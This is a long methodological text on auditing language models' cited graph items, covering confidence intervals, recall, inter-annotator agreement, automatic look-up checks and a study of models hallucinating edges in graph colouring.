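The Wilson interval suits the fully valid rate because each answer counts once. It is too narrow for a pooled item rate if errors tend to cluster within answers. In the baseline's printed answer about the animal in the bushes, one mistake (a deer instead of an elephant) produced three invalid items: the deer and the two edges that start from it. Counting these as three independent failures overstates how much the auditors have learned about the system.

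Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of items per answer and ρ is the correlation between items in the same answer. The invented audit had 230 items in 50 answers, or 4.6 per answer. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.8, and the 230 items would carry about as much information as 82 independent ones. The margin of error on the 76% rate would grow from 5.5 to 9.2 percentage points.

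Auditors who have the result for each answer don't need to guess ρ. They can calculate a clustered standard error, which treats each answer as a group of related items. For a pooled rate P and a total of N items, the formula that Miller gives reduces, apart from a tiny correction, to

SE = √(sum of all (vᵢ − P × nᵢ)²) / N.

The term P × nᵢ is the number of valid items that answer i would contain if it matched the overall rate. When errors bunch together, some answers fall far below this number and others rise above it, so the standard error grows. For example, on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from a formula that treats every question as independent.

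Another method is to resample whole answers. A program draws 50 answers at random, with replacement, from the 50 in the audit, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the items of each drawn answer together and recalculates the rate. After repeating this thousands of times, it takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for all three rates. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples groups in this way. If an audit has several questions about each graph, the program should resample graphs rather than answers, because a confusing graph can cause errors in every answer about it.

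Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 for clustered standard errors, so an audit of 50 answers barely meets it. In simulations of small grouped samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping achieved the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

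Even a rate based on a very large sample can be less precise than the sample size suggests. *GhostCite* (2026) checked 27,973 academic references generated by a DeepSeek model and found 14.23% invalid, with a margin of error of 1.65 percentage points. If the references were independent, the margin would be only 0.4 points. The wider margin is consistent with an adjustment for references that tend to be valid or invalid together.

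Without item counts for each answer, no one can calculate a sound confidence interval for the item rates in the 2024 audit, such as 77% for G-Retriever's nodes.

### How many items did each answer cite?

The published rates give a rough idea of the missing item counts. If every item has the same independent chance p of being valid, an answer with k items is fully valid with probability pᵏ. For G-Retriever, p is about 0.77 and the fully valid rate is 0.62, so

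k = ln(0.62) / ln(0.77) ≈ 1.8.

That is about two items per answer, which matches the elephant example, where G-Retriever cited one node and one edge. The true average is probably higher. When errors cluster in the same answers, fewer answers contain one, so answers with more items could produce the same fully valid rate.

The baseline's figures are harder to reconcile. Its validity rates are 31% for nodes and 12% for edges. If errors were independent, an answer with two nodes and three edges, like the printed one, would be fully valid only 0.02% of the time (0.31² × 0.12³), far below the reported 8%. Either most of the baseline's answers were much shorter than the printed one, or its valid items were concentrated in a few answers.

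If the baseline usually cited more items than G-Retriever, it had more chances to fail, and that explains some of the gap between 8% and 62%. The node and edge rates do not have this problem, at least when pooled.

Item counts help a reader tell how much the errors cluster in particular answers. In the invented audit, answers had an average of 4.6 items and the validity rate was 76%. If errors were independent, about 28% of answers would be fully valid. The actual figure was 58%, so the errors must have been concentrated in a minority of answers, unless the answers varied greatly in length.

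### Raising the rate without improving

A system can raise its validity rate by citing less. If it drops its lowest-confidence items, the rest are more likely to be valid, but the user gets less evidence. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models identical prompts for academic references. Two GPT-5 models returned 3,555 and 3,293 citations, while the other eight returned between 5,393 and 9,117. Comparing only their hallucination rates would hide this difference.

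A model can also raise its validity rate by citing items named in the question. When a question asks what kind of animal is in the bushes, the model can cite "bushes" without using the graph. "Bushes" was the only node in the baseline's printed list that existed in the graph, so some of the baseline's 31% node validity may come from copying words out of the questions. A separate rate for items that the question does not mention would remove this advantage.

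Repetition has a similar effect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could score 100% for factual precision by stating ten times that Biden is a human. They found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text could easily score above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. To address this, they select claims before scoring them. A program gives more weight to claims that are more surprising, given statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". It then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, subject to the rule that no claim in the set implies another.

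For cited nodes and edges, a simpler remedy is to count each distinct item once per answer. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), which evaluates citations from medical knowledge graphs, instead counts an edge again each time a different run cites it. This is reasonable for measuring how often users will see a bad citation, but a few frequently cited edges can then determine the result.

The most extreme way to avoid invalid citations is to cite nothing. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, and all its citations are valid in 60 answers but not in the other 40. Its developers then change it to return an empty list in those 40 cases. The validity rate rises from 60% to 100% whether auditors count empty lists as fully valid or exclude them. Counting them as failures keeps the rate at 60%, but that is unfair when the source structure contains nothing relevant to cite. The safest course is to report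 the share of answers without citations separately.

Real models omit citations, and more often for some kinds of question than others. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked two small open models to support each claim with a passage from the supplied documents. Citation rates were lowest on yes/no questions, where the models often replied with a bare yes or no. On biomedical yes/no questions, a plain prompt scored 82 for correct answers, while two methods that enforced citations scored 69 and 64. Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute the plain prompt's lead to missing citations, but this can't be the full explanation, because a version with no citations at all scored only 39. Even so, an audit with many yes/no questions may contain few citations to check.

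### Precision needs recall beside it

A validity rate is a form of precision: of the items that the model cited, how many were real? It gives no credit for finding the right evidence and no penalty for leaving it out. Recall measures this other side. If an answer needs a certain set of items,

recall = (needed items that the answer cites) / (all needed items).

Li, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Generation*, measured both for cited triples. They gave models facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and asked them questions about people's lives. Each question came with a list of the facts needed to answer it, 6.8 on average. A program checked whether each cited triple exactly matched one in the retrieved part of the graph and whether it was on the list.

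| Model | Cited triples that are valid | Cited triples that are valid and needed | Needed facts cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 36.0% | 43.6% |
| ChatGPT | 96.1% | 29.0% | 50.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | 78.9% | 14.9% | 19.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.2% | 7.7% | 41.1% |

These models are long out of date, but the table shows how a ranking by validity can mislead. Alpaca-7B had a higher validity rate than LLaMA-7B but cited less than half as many of the needed facts. GPT-4 had the highest validity rate and still missed more than half of those facts. Li and colleagues explain that GPT-4 wrote shorter answers with fewer citations, which raised its precision and lowered its recall.

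In another test, they removed three needed facts per question from the graph. Recall fell from 57.1% to 20.4%, because the models could not cite facts they had not received. The validity rate fell only slightly, from 95.5% to 93.9%. Someone monitoring only validity would have had almost no warning that the answers had lost most of their evidence.

Papers also use the word "precision" differently. Li and colleagues use it for the share of citations that are both valid and needed, and call the plain validity rate "correctness". In *Cite What You Explore*, "citation precision" is the share of cited edges that a language model judges relevant to the patient's risk of disease.

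Recall takes more work to measure than validity because someone has to list the items each question needs. A question may have several good sets of evidence, and if the list contains only one of them, a model that uses another will be marked down. Annotators who checked 50 of the lists made by Li and colleagues gave them a relevance score of 0.84 out of 1 for narrowly worded questions and 0.73 for more natural ones. An audit without such lists can count the distinct items in each answer, which is easier but only a partial substitute. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports the length of captions as well as recall, so that readers can see whether a lower hallucination rate came from describing less of the picture.

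## Do human auditors agree, and what do they miss?

The 2024 audit includes no agreement figures, so a reader can't tell whether a second person would also have found 77% of G-Retriever's nodes valid. Two careful people can reach different verdicts on the same edge, even when they check it against the same graph.

### Cases that need a written rule

Suppose the elephant graph has two nodes named "tree", only one of which is near the elephant, and an answer cites (elephant, near, tree). One auditor might accept the edge because one of the trees is near the elephant. Another might reject it because the answer has already mentioned "the tree by the fence", which is the other tree. Auditors can avoid this disagreement by agreeing beforehand to accept an edge if it exists for any node with the cited name. If the answer also describes the node or mentions it again, every statement has to fit the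 same node.

Models also paraphrase relations. Where the graph has "in" for an elephant's location, an answer may have "among", "inside" or "hiding in". Auditors can list the accepted equivalents for each relation before they start. "Among" might go on the list, but "hiding in" should not, because it adds a claim about what the elephant is doing.

Edge direction is hard to judge because some reversed edges are still correct. The triple (bushes, around, elephant) reverses the stored edge (elephant, in, bushes) but describes the same scene, while (bushes, in, elephant) does not. The rule can list the relations that work both ways, such as "next to", and the pairs that mirror each other, such as "above" and "below", and require the stored direction for all other edges.

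Some cited edges are not in the graph but can be inferred from it. For example, if the graph has an elephant in the bushes and the bushes on the grass, an auditor might accept (elephant, on, grass). The simplest rule is to mark such an edge invalid and label it "implied", so that readers who prefer a more lenient rule can recount.

Sang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAtlas*, wrote similar rules for graphs of web searches, in which an edge can show that one search supplied evidence for a later one. Each rule covers when to add an edge and when to omit it. Two annotators independently labelled 100 graphs, and five authors reviewed the disputed edges. Following their general principle of "visible contribution, not possible relevance", they required the later search to reuse a concrete clue and deleted edges that rested only on shared words such as "site" or "profile".

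### An early protocol for basketball reports

The same disputes arose over texts that older neural networks generated from data tables. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked three people to mark every factual error in 21 reports of basketball games. They recruited through a crowdsourcing site and tested candidates on a report with known errors. Only four of 18 candidates found the 70% of errors needed to pass.

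The annotators marked incorrect words and labeled each error by type, such as number, name or word. Thomson and Reiter then merged the three sets of annotations by majority vote. When a sentence could be corrected in several ways, annotators were supposed to choose the correction with the fewest errors. For example, if a report credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and six rebounds, the annotator should mark one wrong name rather than two wrong numbers. Statements only had to be true in the real world, so a correct guess that went beyond the data did not count as an error.

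The three annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report. After Thomson and Reiter corrected labels that broke the rules, all three annotators agreed on the type of 237 errors. For another 103, two annotators agreed on the type and the third marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter inspected cases like these and concluded that the third annotator had usually missed a real error. A majority vote still counts these errors, but it discards any real error that only one annotator notices.

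Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, applied the protocol to 90 reports. Each report took each annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 in total. The annotators still disagreed about some sentences. In one, the system had called a player "Dwyane Dragic". Two annotators took this to mean Goran Dragic and marked seven errors, while the third took it to mean Lou Williams and marked nine.

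### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two auditors independently check the same 100 cited items, nearly all of which are valid:

| | Auditor B: valid | Auditor B: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: valid | 93 | 3 |
| Auditor A: invalid | 2 | 2 |

Raw agreement (Pₒ) is the share of items that both auditors label the same way. Here it is (93 + 2)/100, or 95%.

Two people who mark almost everything valid will often agree even if they aren't paying attention. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

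κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each auditor had handed out the same number of "valid" and "invalid" labels at random. Auditor A marked 96 items valid and auditor B marked 95, so

Pₑ = 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914
κ = (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.42.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On a widely used verbal scale, 0.42 counts as "moderate".

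Gwet's AC1 has the same formula but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, Pₑ is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items marked valid. Here q is 0.955, so Pₑ is 0.086 and AC1 is about 0.95, which counts as "almost perfect". Gwet reasons that auditors agree by chance only when they guess, and that those who give nearly every item the same label are probably not guessing much.

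Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 0.05. Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ, which is 2 × 191 × 9 / (200 × 199), or 0.086. Alpha is therefore about 0.42, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it can handle more than two auditors, missing labels and graded scales.

Both calculations use 0.086, but it is the expected disagreement in alpha and the expected agreement in AC1, so the same 100 items can score 0.42 on alpha and 0.95 on AC1.

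Kappa depends heavily on how common invalid items are. In the invented audit of 50 answers, the auditors also agreed on 95% of items (219 of 230), but almost a quarter were invalid, so kappa would be about 0.87. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two raters who agreed on 13 of 14 items. Kappa is always zero when one rater gives every item the same label and the other does not. It can also be negative. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports −0.11 for two annotators who gave identical scores 79% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

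Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and disagree about whether it is a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes both positions. Gwet objects that kappa's Pₑ is calculated as if the rater had assigned every label at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items are nearly all alike.

In the audit of cited items, the two auditors marked seven of the 100 items invalid between them but agreed on only two. The overall validity rate is between 93% and 98% however the disputes are settled, but the audit can't provide a reliable list of invalid items, perhaps for testing a program. The low kappa is useful because it reflects this disagreement, which isn't apparent from the AC1 of 0.95.

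The table of four counts is the most useful thing to report because readers can calculate every agreement measure from it. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends reporting kappa together with raw agreement and a measure such as AC1. In its own annotations, average agreement was 95% and AC1 was 0.945, but kappa suggested only moderate agreement. The figures should come from the labels auditors gave before discussing them, as in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026).

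James also recommends confidence intervals. For the 100 items, a standard formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0 to 0.84, so a kappa of 0.60 in another audit would be very weak evidence of better agreement than the 0.42 here.

### Estimating what both auditors missed

High agreement shows that auditors apply the rules consistently, but James warns that their labels may still be wrong. If two auditors both overlook a reversed edge, they count as agreeing about it.

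The overlap between the auditors gives a rough estimate of how many invalid items both missed. In the table, auditor A marked four items invalid and auditor B marked five, with two in common, so B found half of A's four. If B also found half of all the invalid items, there were ten in total, and three of them are among the 93 that both auditors passed. The true validity rate would then be 90%, which is lower than the rate from either way of settling the disputes.

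This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that every flag is correct and that the auditors' misses are unrelated. Wrong flags make the estimate too high, and errors that are hard for everyone to see make it too low. The estimate is also very imprecise because the auditors' flags have only two items in common.

### Errors that a single reading misses

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied missed errors in 541 chatbot answers to medical questions. Twenty annotators, including medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, marked the sections of each answer that contained a factual error. GPT-5 judged the same sections.

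Cecil and Freedman then selected 834 sections for a further check, or adjudication. In 95% of these, the annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Each section went to both medical experts, who relied on what they already knew, and fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence.

When an annotator marked an error, the medical experts agreed 87% of the time. But an individual annotator found only 21% of the sections with errors. The figures were 75% and 20% when measured against the fact-checkers' verdicts.

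Among the annotators, the medical professionals found the fewest errors (12%), followed by the students (22%) and the AI researchers (37%). The students and researchers had to consult at least one source per answer and the professionals did not, which may explain the order. But the groups read different sections, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Differences in the instructions explain some of the misses. The annotators did not have to check the chatbot's references, whereas the medical experts' instructions gave a non-existent publication as an example of a minor error. The adjudicators also saw the earlier reviewers' comments, which could have swayed them. The medical experts recorded an error in 65% of their judgements at the step before they assessed the comments, although they could go back and revise. Everyone may also have missed some errors, because most sections that the annotators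 and GPT-5 all passed never reached an adjudicator.

The adjudicators did not agree well. Two medical experts judged each of 114 sections. They both found an error in 90, both found none in two, and disagreed about 22. Raw agreement was 81%, but alpha was 0.05. AC1, calculated from the same counts, would be about 0.76. The low alpha partly reflects real disagreement about which sections were free of errors. At least one expert found no error in 24 sections, but both experts found none in only two of those. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections.

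Incomplete human labels can make a good automatic check look useless. Cecil and Freedman first scored GPT-5 using only the sections on which all the annotators agreed, and just six of those had errors. On these sections, 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct. When the adjudicated sections were included, 90% were correct. The 90% may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5's flags had partly determined which sections the adjudicators saw. In new runs of the same model, 81% to 82% of the flags were correct.

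Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing collection of medical answers with expert labels. Medical experts reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the labels treated as correct, and found errors in 51. Some of these errors may have been outside the scope of the original labels, which focused on potential harm to patients.

An auditor checking a list of cited edges against the graph has an easier job than a doctor judging a paragraph of advice, so the 20% figure does not estimate how many invalid edges a graph auditor would find. The lesson about sources applies more directly, because an auditor who knows the subject may accept a familiar fact without looking it up.

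### Marking errors in running text

Auditors who work from prose have to find the errors as well as judge them. Researchers often measure agreement on this task with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the precision and recall of one auditor's marks when the other's are taken as correct.

Two auditors can report similar error rates while largely disagreeing about which passages are wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in summaries. In the longer summaries, one marked 176 errors and the other 154, but their agreement (F1) was only about 0.34 when any overlap between marks counted as a match, and about 0.20 when the type of error also had to match. For shorter summaries, the scores were 0.28 and 0.11.

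Human annotators agree somewhat more on translation errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human annotation and found an F1 of at most 0.51 for overlapping marks.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared language models with skilled human annotators on three tasks. One task, marking errors in texts generated from data, is close to auditing answers about tables. Overall, the models made mistakes at a similar rate to the skilled crowdworkers but agreed only moderately with the human annotators.

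The low agreement between people is a reason to separate extracting claims from checking them. If one person first lists the items the answer claims, the auditors can judge whether each item is valid without having to decide where an error begins and ends.

### Labels that are wrong or ambiguous

Published labels contain mistakes too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example pairs a document with a statement that the document may or may not support. Four language models judged every example, and the researchers kept those where at least one model disagreed with the published label. Three further model checks assessed the reasoning, leaving 344 examples for people to inspect.

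Two annotators read each of the 344 examples. They judged 117 to be mislabelled, which is 6.7% of the full set (the paper also gives 6.6%), and 159, or 9.1%, to be ambiguous. In the other 68, the model was wrong. These are minimum rates, because nobody inspected the remaining 1,405 examples. The annotators were also judging the models' written reasoning, and may have been persuaded to reject some correct labels.

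The annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples in their first round. Seo and colleagues re-examined 171 of the disputed cases to separate annotator mistakes from real ambiguity.

Written rules could remove some of the ambiguity. One document used both "United" and "Red Devils" for the football club Manchester United, and an annotator who didn't know they were the same club might reject a correct statement. In other examples, a number was 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the statement. Auditors of a graph or table can agree on a list of alternative names and a rounding rule. Missing context, the most common type at 38% of the ambiguous examples, is harder to fix.

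When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained to check facts, fell from second to fifth in the ranking.

### When the auditors are the authors

*Verifying the Verifiers* had five of its authors inspect the examples. Authors also settled the disputes in *SearchAtlas* and merged the annotations in the basketball protocol. Authors know the rules best, but they may also hope for a particular result.

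The risk is greatest when authors compare their own system with a baseline and know which one wrote each answer. Suppose two systems are equally good and 10% of each one's items are borderline. An auditor who passes all the borderline items from one and fails all those from the other creates a gap of 10 percentage points. Bias of this size could not produce the gaps in the 2024 audit, which were 46 points for nodes and 64 for edges, but it could produce many of the smaller improvements that papers report.

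Blinding reduces this risk. Someone who isn't auditing removes the system names, puts all the answers into the same format and shuffles them. But an auditor may still recognize a system by its typical mistakes.

A second auditor needs to check only a random subsample to estimate agreement, provided it includes both easy and hard items. If two auditors agree on 95 of 100 items, the 95% interval for raw agreement is about 89% to 98%, or wider if the items come from only a few answers. The organizers can also plant false edges, for example by reversing real ones, and count how many each auditor catches. This measures missed errors directly, much as Thomson and Reiter's entrance test did.

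A third person, preferably someone who did not build either system, can then adjudicate the disputes. The adjudicator should name the rule behind each decision. If a dispute leads to a new rule, the auditors need to apply it to the earlier items as well. The adjudicator should also check a random sample of the items on which the auditors agreed, because both may have missed the same error.

Finally, researchers can publish each auditor's original labels alongside the adjudicated ones. Cecil and Freedman released their individual judgements, which show how rarely two medical experts cleared the same section. Readers could not have seen this from a single final verdict for each section.

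## How does an automatic look-up check work, and where does it fail?

A program applies its rules the same way every time, whereas two people who audit the same answers disagree about some items and overlook others. A program is also fast. *GraphInfer-Bench* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran about 250 lines of checking rules over 66,000 texts about graphs in under five minutes on an ordinary processor. But a program also repeats its mistakes every time, and many of them happen before it looks anything up.

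### The algorithm on a small graph

A look-up check has seven steps:

1. Extract the claimed items. If the prompt required a fixed format, the program reads them from a list. Otherwise it has to find them in ordinary prose.
2. Normalize the names, for example by removing capitals and articles and turning plurals into singulars.
3. Link each name to an identifier in the source structure, with the help of a list of alternative names.
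4. Test each node. It passes if its name links to an identifier.
5. Test each edge. Both endpoints must exist, and the source structure must contain an edge between them with the same relation and direction.
6. Compare any attributes in the answer with the stored ones.
7. Count the valid items and calculate the rates.

In the invented scene graph, a grey elephant (node 0) is in the bushes (node 1), and the bushes are on the grass (node 2). Suppose a model cites three nodes and three edges from it:

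| Claimed item | After linking | Look-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown elephant | node 0, brown | node 0 is grey | invalid |
| bush | node 1 | node exists | valid |
| deer | no match | none possible | invalid |
| (elephant, in, bushes) | (0, in, 1) | edge exists | valid |
| (grass, under, bushes) | (2, under, 1), rewritten as (1, on, 2) | edge exists | valid |
| (elephant, on, grass) | (0, on, 2) | no such edge | invalid |

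Three of the six items are valid, so the item validity rate is 50%. That figure depends on the program's rules. Without a rule that "under" reverses "on", the program would reject (grass, under, bushes), and the rate would fall to 33%. If the program ignored attributes, it would accept the brown elephant, and the rate would rise to 67%. If it checked only whether the named nodes and endpoints exist, it would reject just the deer, and the rate would be 83%.

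### Errors before the look-up

Extraction causes missed mentions, which are items that the program never finds and so never tests. A program that takes the shortcut of searching the answer for names in the graph can never detect an invented node. In the example, it would find the elephant, the bushes and the grass, but it would miss the deer, which isn't in the graph.

A fixed answer format prevents most missed mentions if the model keeps to it. Peng and colleagues asked for one line per node. On one task, a system called LLaGA copied the blank template into 11% of its answers without filling it in. The scoring program counted those as failures to answer, but a carelessly written citation checker might count a blank template as fully valid because it contains no invalid items. Peng and colleagues also found that six of their systems usually kept writing long after the answer ended. Their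 program read only the first complete answer, which suited their purpose, but the designer of a citation checker has to decide whether to count items in the extra text.

Extraction can also pick up text that isn't a claim. One rule in *GraphInfer-Bench* requires every node number in an explanation to lie within the graph's range. Some products in the source data had only a placeholder for a title, such as "Item (node 821252)", and the program at first treated these numbers as invented nodes. After the rule was changed to match only "Node" with a capital letter, two out-of-range references remained in the 66,000 texts. The rule still passes any number within the range, even if the explanation says something false about that node, and it can't detect an invented title. Peng and colleagues used language models to check for those faults.

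A crude rule for normalizing names can damage them. Removing the final "s" turns "grass" into "gras", which matches nothing unless the program changes the stored name as well. A better rule for plurals turns "glasses" into "glass", but if the picture shows a glass of water and the model cites a pair of glasses, the program accepts the wrong item.

Linking can also reject a correct item or accept an invented one. A program that compares exact names rejects "shrubs" when the graph has "bushes". A list of aliases fixes the cases that its author thought of. Many systems go further and compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. This handles aliases that nobody listed. But some node is always the nearest, even when the graph has no correct match, so a program that accepts loose matches may link an invented "deer" to "elephant" and count it as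 correct.

Relations are harder still, because a program needs its own rules for the reversed and implied edges that a human auditor might accept. Every rule that removes false flags can also let some faults through. For example, a rule that accepts (elephant, on, grass) because the bushes are on the grass would also accept (bird, on, grass) for a bird in a tree that is on the grass.

The source data can also cause errors. The rules in *GraphInfer-Bench* rejected 672 texts, 671 of which had a malformed label. Peng and colleagues traced these labels to a loading program that cut the category "Patio, Lawn & Garden" at its first comma. Missing records also cause false flags, which better matching can't prevent.

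Only the final look-up is exact. If extraction, linking and relation matching each handle 95% of items correctly, and their errors are independent, the whole check handles only about 86% correctly.

### An early check on image captions

Researchers used this kind of program well before the current language models. CHAIR, the 2018 metric from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, compares the objects in a caption with people's annotations of the picture. The program splits the caption into words, makes them singular, and uses a list of synonyms to map them to 80 types of object, so that "player", for example, becomes "person". A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog.

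The annotations combine outlines people drew around objects with captions people wrote. Both sources have gaps. The outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, so the word "table" could be counted as a hallucination when the image shows a coffee table. People also leave many objects out of captions. Using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, which the paper describes as incorrect. With both sources, the models of the time hallucinated an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions on the standard test set.

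CHAIR is reliable for the 80 object types on its fixed list, but it doesn't check for any others. The list includes elephants but not deer, so the metric would miss an invented deer. It doesn't test relations between objects either. Researchers still use it. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applied it to detailed descriptions of pictures.

### Invented edges in graph colouring

CHAIR tests only whether objects exist, and for some tasks such a test would miss the main problem. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 looked for mistakes in proposed graph colourings. A valid colouring gives each vertex (node) a colour so that no two vertices joined by an edge share a colour. When GPT-4 hallucinated, it typically picked two vertices of the same colour and asserted an edge between them that was not in the prompt.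 It never invented a vertex name, so a check on vertices alone would have missed these errors.

In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) studied this fault in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They tested two OpenAI models (o1-mini and o3-mini), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, and DeepSeek-R1. They ran o3-mini and Grok at several levels of reasoning effort.

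The main test had 500 random graphs with eight vertices and between 14 and 23 edges, out of a possible 28. For each graph, the model had to find a colouring with four colours or answer that none existed. A valid colouring existed for 306 of the graphs. The prompt listed every edge in one of two wordings. The mathematical wording gave pairs of vertices numbered 0 to 7. The other described eight people, from Alice to Heather, who did not want to wear the same colour shirt as any of their friends. Each model answered each problem five times in each wording.

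Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the colourable graphs wrong in the mathematical wording and more than 20% in the friends wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok made no mistakes in the mathematical wording and two and five respectively in the friends wording, out of 2,500 answers each. For almost every model, the most common mistake was to say that a colourable graph could not be coloured.

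An invented edge could cause this mistake, because each edge rules out some colourings. For example, one prompt that Heyman and Zylberberg print lists 21 edges. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 are all connected to one another, and each is also connected to vertices 5 and 7. The first three therefore need three different colours, and vertices 5 and 7 must share the fourth, which they can do because the prompt lists no edge between them. If a model invents that edge, it has five vertices that all need different colours, and it will conclude that four colours aren't enough.

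#### How the study found false edges

Heyman and Zylberberg looked for such edges with hand-written parsers that searched the models' text for claims about edges. People then reviewed the apparently false claims, threw out those the parsers had misread, and used these mistakes to improve the parsers.

This review removes false flags, but it can't recover a false edge that the parsers missed, so the rates are approximate lower bounds. The paper does not report how many flags the reviewers rejected, which would have shown how well the parsers worked without review.

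OpenAI and Google did not show the reasoning of their models in the study, so the search for false edges relied on the short explanations that came with those models' answers. Only o3-mini at high effort and Gemini gave detailed enough explanations, and for these two Heyman and Zylberberg searched only the answers that called a graph impossible. They collected no data on false edges for o1-mini or for o3-mini at lower effort. They also did not look for real edges that a model had left out, since a parser can find a false statement more easily than a missing one.

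Every model for which data is available asserted edges that the prompt did not list. The reported rate is the share of responses with at least one false edge, so a response with one false edge counts the same as one with ten. The rate also covers the whole chain of reasoning, where models sometimes corrected false edges. A check of cited evidence would normally cover only the items in the final answer, so its rate isn't comparable to this one.

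#### Do the false edges explain the wrong answers?

A false edge in a wrong answer may not have caused the mistake, so Heyman and Zylberberg added the model's false edges to the real graph and tested whether a colouring still existed. If none did, the answer "impossible" would have been right for the graph the model described.

| Model and wording | Colourable graphs called impossible | Answers that the false edges would make right |
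|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, friends | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematical | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, mathematical | 143 | 17 (12%) |

False edges could therefore explain most of the DeepSeek and Gemini errors in these rows, but only a small part of Grok's. Grok's other 126 wrong answers may have had different causes, or may have come from false edges that the parsers missed.

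Some of the matches could be coincidences. In a graph with many edges, a single extra edge often removes the last valid colouring, so an invented edge might fit the wrong answer without having caused it. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Heyman and Zylberberg call the matches evidence rather than proof.

#### A preference for high-numbered vertices

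The models mostly invented edges between the highest-numbered vertices, although the graphs were random and so each possible edge was missing about equally often. The most common false edge was generally (6, 7), followed by (5, 6) and, less often, (5, 7). When the prompt described the graph as friendships, the most common false edge was between George and Heather, the last two people on the list.

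This made possible a second experiment that did not depend on the parsers. Heyman and Zylberberg generated 400 colourable graphs with 20 to 23 edges, each of which could be made uncolourable by adding one edge. They then generated another set in the same way, but also required that the edge (6, 7) be missing and that adding it make the graph uncolourable. If models tend to invent that edge, they should make more mistakes on the second set.

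For almost all models and wordings, the error rate was higher on the first new set than on the original colourable graphs, and higher still on the second. The exceptions were mostly models that made very few errors. The share of wrong answers that false edges could explain also rose greatly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Grok at low effort, the two models with low shares in the original test.

Another of the study's experiments makes it less likely that the errors on the second set came from harder colourings, even though a graph that is one edge away from impossible may have few valid ones. Heyman and Zylberberg took 711 colourable graphs with either 19 or 20 edges and scored each by how easily someone could colour it one vertex at a time without going back. Among graphs with the same number of edges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 tended to make fewer mistakes on those that were harder by this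 measure. Heyman and Zylberberg can't explain this result, and they tested only two models.

The models also invented edges in larger graphs. With 12 vertices and six colours, o3-mini and Grok at high effort got at most a few percent of the problems wrong, though this was much more than with eight vertices. Most of the colourable graphs that they called impossible would have been impossible to colour if the invented edges had been real. The exception was Grok in the mathematical wording, where this was true of only 9 of 24 graphs. The most common false edge was now (10, 11), again between the last two vertices.

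Because of this bias, an audit that looked only at the first few nodes of each graph could miss most of the false edges, so anyone who checks citations has reason to sample items with care. The graphs also fit easily into a prompt, and the models added false edges even though the prompt included the full list. Supplying the right data therefore does not guarantee that every edge in the answer is real.

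### What is known about newer models

The models in the colouring study date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Two benchmarks from 2026 cover somewhat newer models, but neither measures how often those models invent edges in a long answer.

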